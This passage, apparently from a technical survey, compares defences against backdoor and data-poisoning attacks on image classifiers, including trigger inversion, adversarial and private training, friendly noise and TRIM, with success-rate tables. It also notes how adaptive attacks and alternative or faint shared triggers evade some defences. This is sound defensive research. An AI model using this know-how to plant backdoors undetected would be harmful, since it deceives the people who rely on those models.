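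*Universal Soldier* uses the same kind of perturbation to detect backdoors. For each class, Xu and colleagues first compute a targeted universal perturbation from only 300 clean images, using the image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They then refine it for up to 500 steps with a loss that rewards reaching that class, preserving the image's structure and keeping the mask small. Like Neural Cleanse, the method flags classes that can be reached with a small change. Neural Cleanse starts its search from a random pattern and, according to Xu and colleagues, mostly adjusts the mask. *Universal Soldier* starts from a perturbation that already works on many images, and poisoning should make this perturbation especially small for the attacker's target class.

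| Backdoored models | Found by Neural Cleanse | Found by Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patches | 93 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, larger patches | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| CIFAR-10, Latent Backdoor (an optimised patch) | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware triggers | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Neither method raised a false alarm on any of the 65 clean models. In the last row, the attacker gave every image a different trigger, as in the attack by Anh Nguyen and Anh Tran, yet one shared perturbation exposed the backdoor in all 15 models. Neural Cleanse probably failed there because its search failed. Its recovered triggers had an average size of 0.0, and a mask of size zero leaves the image unchanged, so it cannot be a trigger. Fifteen models with one architecture and one dataset are a small sample, but they show that varying the trigger doesn't guarantee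 protection against inversion.

The method's speed is less certain. Xu and colleagues report 267 seconds per ImageNet model, compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse, but this seems to exclude the time taken to compute the initial perturbation, which they say a defender can reuse for similar models. A perturbation computed on a different model contains no information about the backdoor in the model being tested, so all of that information would have to come from the refinement.

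### Defences that do not look for a pattern

Other defences weaken a backdoor without recovering its trigger. Yu and colleagues tested six against the clean-label attacks they had compared at a common budget of 16/255, using the same CIFAR-10 setup with a ResNet-18. Adversarial training trains the model on perturbed images, and differentially private training limits how much any one image can influence the weights. The frequency filter removes fine detail, fine-tuning continues training on clean images, and Scale-Up scales up an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

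| Defence | Narcissus | Sleeper Agent | Hidden Trigger | Yu and colleagues' attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% | 75% | 93% | about 91% |
| Adversarial training | 13% | 14% | 14% | 15% | 83% |
| Data augmentation | 23% | 27% | 25% | 40% | 87–91% |
| Scale-Up | 11% | 27% | 31% | 32% | 79–83% |
| Differentially private training | 15% | 15% | 14% | 12% | 75–77% |
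| Frequency filter | 16% | 27% | 20% | 28% | 84–88% |
| Fine-tuning | 10% | 11% | 10% | 13% | 88–89% |

The undefended success rates come from the paper's main comparison. A failed attack has a success rate of about 10%, and adversarial training, private training and fine-tuning all reduced every attack to near that rate, whether its training perturbation was shared, as in Narcissus, or made for each image. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy the least, by two or three points, but it requires clean training data that the defender can trust. Private training reduced accuracy by about 15 points.

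The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the attacks had different success rates to begin with. After subtracting the floor, Narcissus and Sleeper Agent each kept about a third of their original success under data augmentation. Scale-Up and the frequency filter hurt Narcissus more than Sleeper Agent, which fits the usual argument that a shared trigger is easier to find. But Hidden Trigger, which perturbs each image separately as Sleeper Agent does, lost as large a share of its success to the frequency filter as Narcissus did.

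None of the attacks in the table was designed with the defences in mind. When Yu and colleagues redesigned their attack to counter a particular defence, it succeeded 34% of the time against adversarial training and 52% to 66% of the time against augmentation, private training and the filter. A low success rate for an attack that wasn't designed to counter a defence is therefore only weak evidence that the defence would stop one that was.

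### Why small noise disrupts finely fitted poisons

Per-image perturbations can be fragile. In gradient matching, a change of only a few levels per pixel must make each poisoned image push the weights in a very different direction from the one it naturally would. Liu and colleagues plotted how well the gradients match as the perturbation varies, and found that for some images they match well only within a narrow range of perturbations. A perturbation in that range stops working if the pixels change slightly, because the gradient there changes quickly.

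Their defence moves the pixels on purpose. After five passes of ordinary training, the defender computes for each image $x_i$ the noise

$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(F_\theta(x_i + \epsilon)\,\|\,F_\theta(x_i)\right) - \lambda \|\epsilon\|_2 .$$

The first term measures how much the noise changes the model's output, and the second rewards large noise, so the result is close to the largest noise that leaves the output nearly unchanged. Training then continues on the images with this "friendly" noise and small random noise that changes at every step. Each kind of noise was limited to 16 levels.

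The defence reduced Sleeper Agent's average success rate over 24 poisoned datasets from 83.48% to 21.52%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.56% to 89.76%. Against an attack that uses gradient matching to make the model misclassify one chosen image, the success rate was 10% with friendly noise alone and between 0% and 5% with random noise alone, but two of the three types of random noise tested lowered accuracy by about four points. The defence held up fairly well when Liu and colleagues prepared Sleeper Agent with knowledge of it, with the attack succeeding about 31% of the time, plus or minus roughly nine points.

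All five attacks in their main results perturb each poisoned image separately, so the results do not show whether a shared trigger would survive the same noise better. It seems plausible that it would, because a pattern fitted to many different photographs cannot depend on the exact pixels of one.

In the same comparison, Spectral Signatures, a defence that looks for outlying images in the model's feature space, cut Sleeper Agent's success to 37.17% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This is direct evidence that the poisoned images shared a trace, even though the attacker had given each one different noise. They were distinctive enough as a group for the defence to remove many of them.

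### Triggers the attacker never planted

Recovering a trigger does not necessarily lead to a full repair of the model. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) that many different patterns can activate the same backdoor. They trained models with four dirty-label attacks, two with shared triggers and two with triggers that vary by image. For each model, they computed $d$, the average change that the planted trigger causes in the last hidden layer's features. Moving the features of clean images along $d$ raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

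Abad and colleagues then searched for a new perturbation for each test image that raised the target score and moved the features along $d$. On CIFAR-10, these alternative triggers still worked after two repair methods had reduced the planted trigger's success rate almost to chance. After BAN, the planted triggers succeeded 9% to 21% of the time and the alternatives 74% to 87%. After Neural Attention Distillation, which trains the model to imitate a clean one, the planted triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%. Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on images that carried the planted trigger and their correct labels, as a defender might after a successful inversion. This usually removed the response to the planted trigger, except when the trigger was input-aware, but the alternatives often remained highly effective.

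It is less clear that the alternatives use the backdoor. Optimising a separate perturbation for each image can often make even a clean model give a chosen answer, and the paper reports no test of its guided search on clean models. The direction $d$ leads towards the target class, but an ordinary adversarial perturbation may lead there too, so $d$ does not settle the question. The experiments do establish that a low success rate for the recovered trigger is not enough to declare a model repaired.

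Abad and colleagues point out that alternative triggers make a backdoor easier to detect, because the defender can expose it with any pattern that activates it. This would explain how *Universal Soldier* could find a shared perturbation for models with input-aware triggers. Abad and colleagues leave open whether a single alternative trigger can work across many images.

### Larger and more varied triggers

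A defender can also look for the trigger in each image as it reaches the deployed model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, published such a method, TRIM, in September. It needs only the model's predictions:

1. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions.
2. TRIM sets aside regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these probably show the main object or the background.
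3. It paints over each remaining region in turn with plausible content and asks the model for a new prediction.
4. If the prediction changes, it marks the region as suspicious.
5. It paints over all the marked regions together and uses the model's answer for the resulting image.

On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of 7-by-7-pixel triggers from 96.98% to 1.07%. The rate fell from 88.21% to 2.03% for a trigger spread over several places, and from 91.56% to 3.45% for a pair of separate triggers. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, which used smaller triggers, average accuracy on clean images dropped from 91.89% to 85.83%. Each repainting takes almost six seconds with the best image-painting model and 0.02 seconds with a simpler method.

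The steps do not require the trigger to be the same in every image, but repetition helps because TRIM stores the features of regions it has already checked and reuses the result when a similar region appears. Input-aware triggers, which differ between images, rarely match a stored region and are also harder to isolate. They still succeeded 16.34% of the time, the highest rate in the tests. But the experiments did not include a universal perturbation, and a square of 7 by 7 pixels covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. A faint shared pattern over the whole image might be even harder to remove, because painting over one small region would leave most of the pattern in place.
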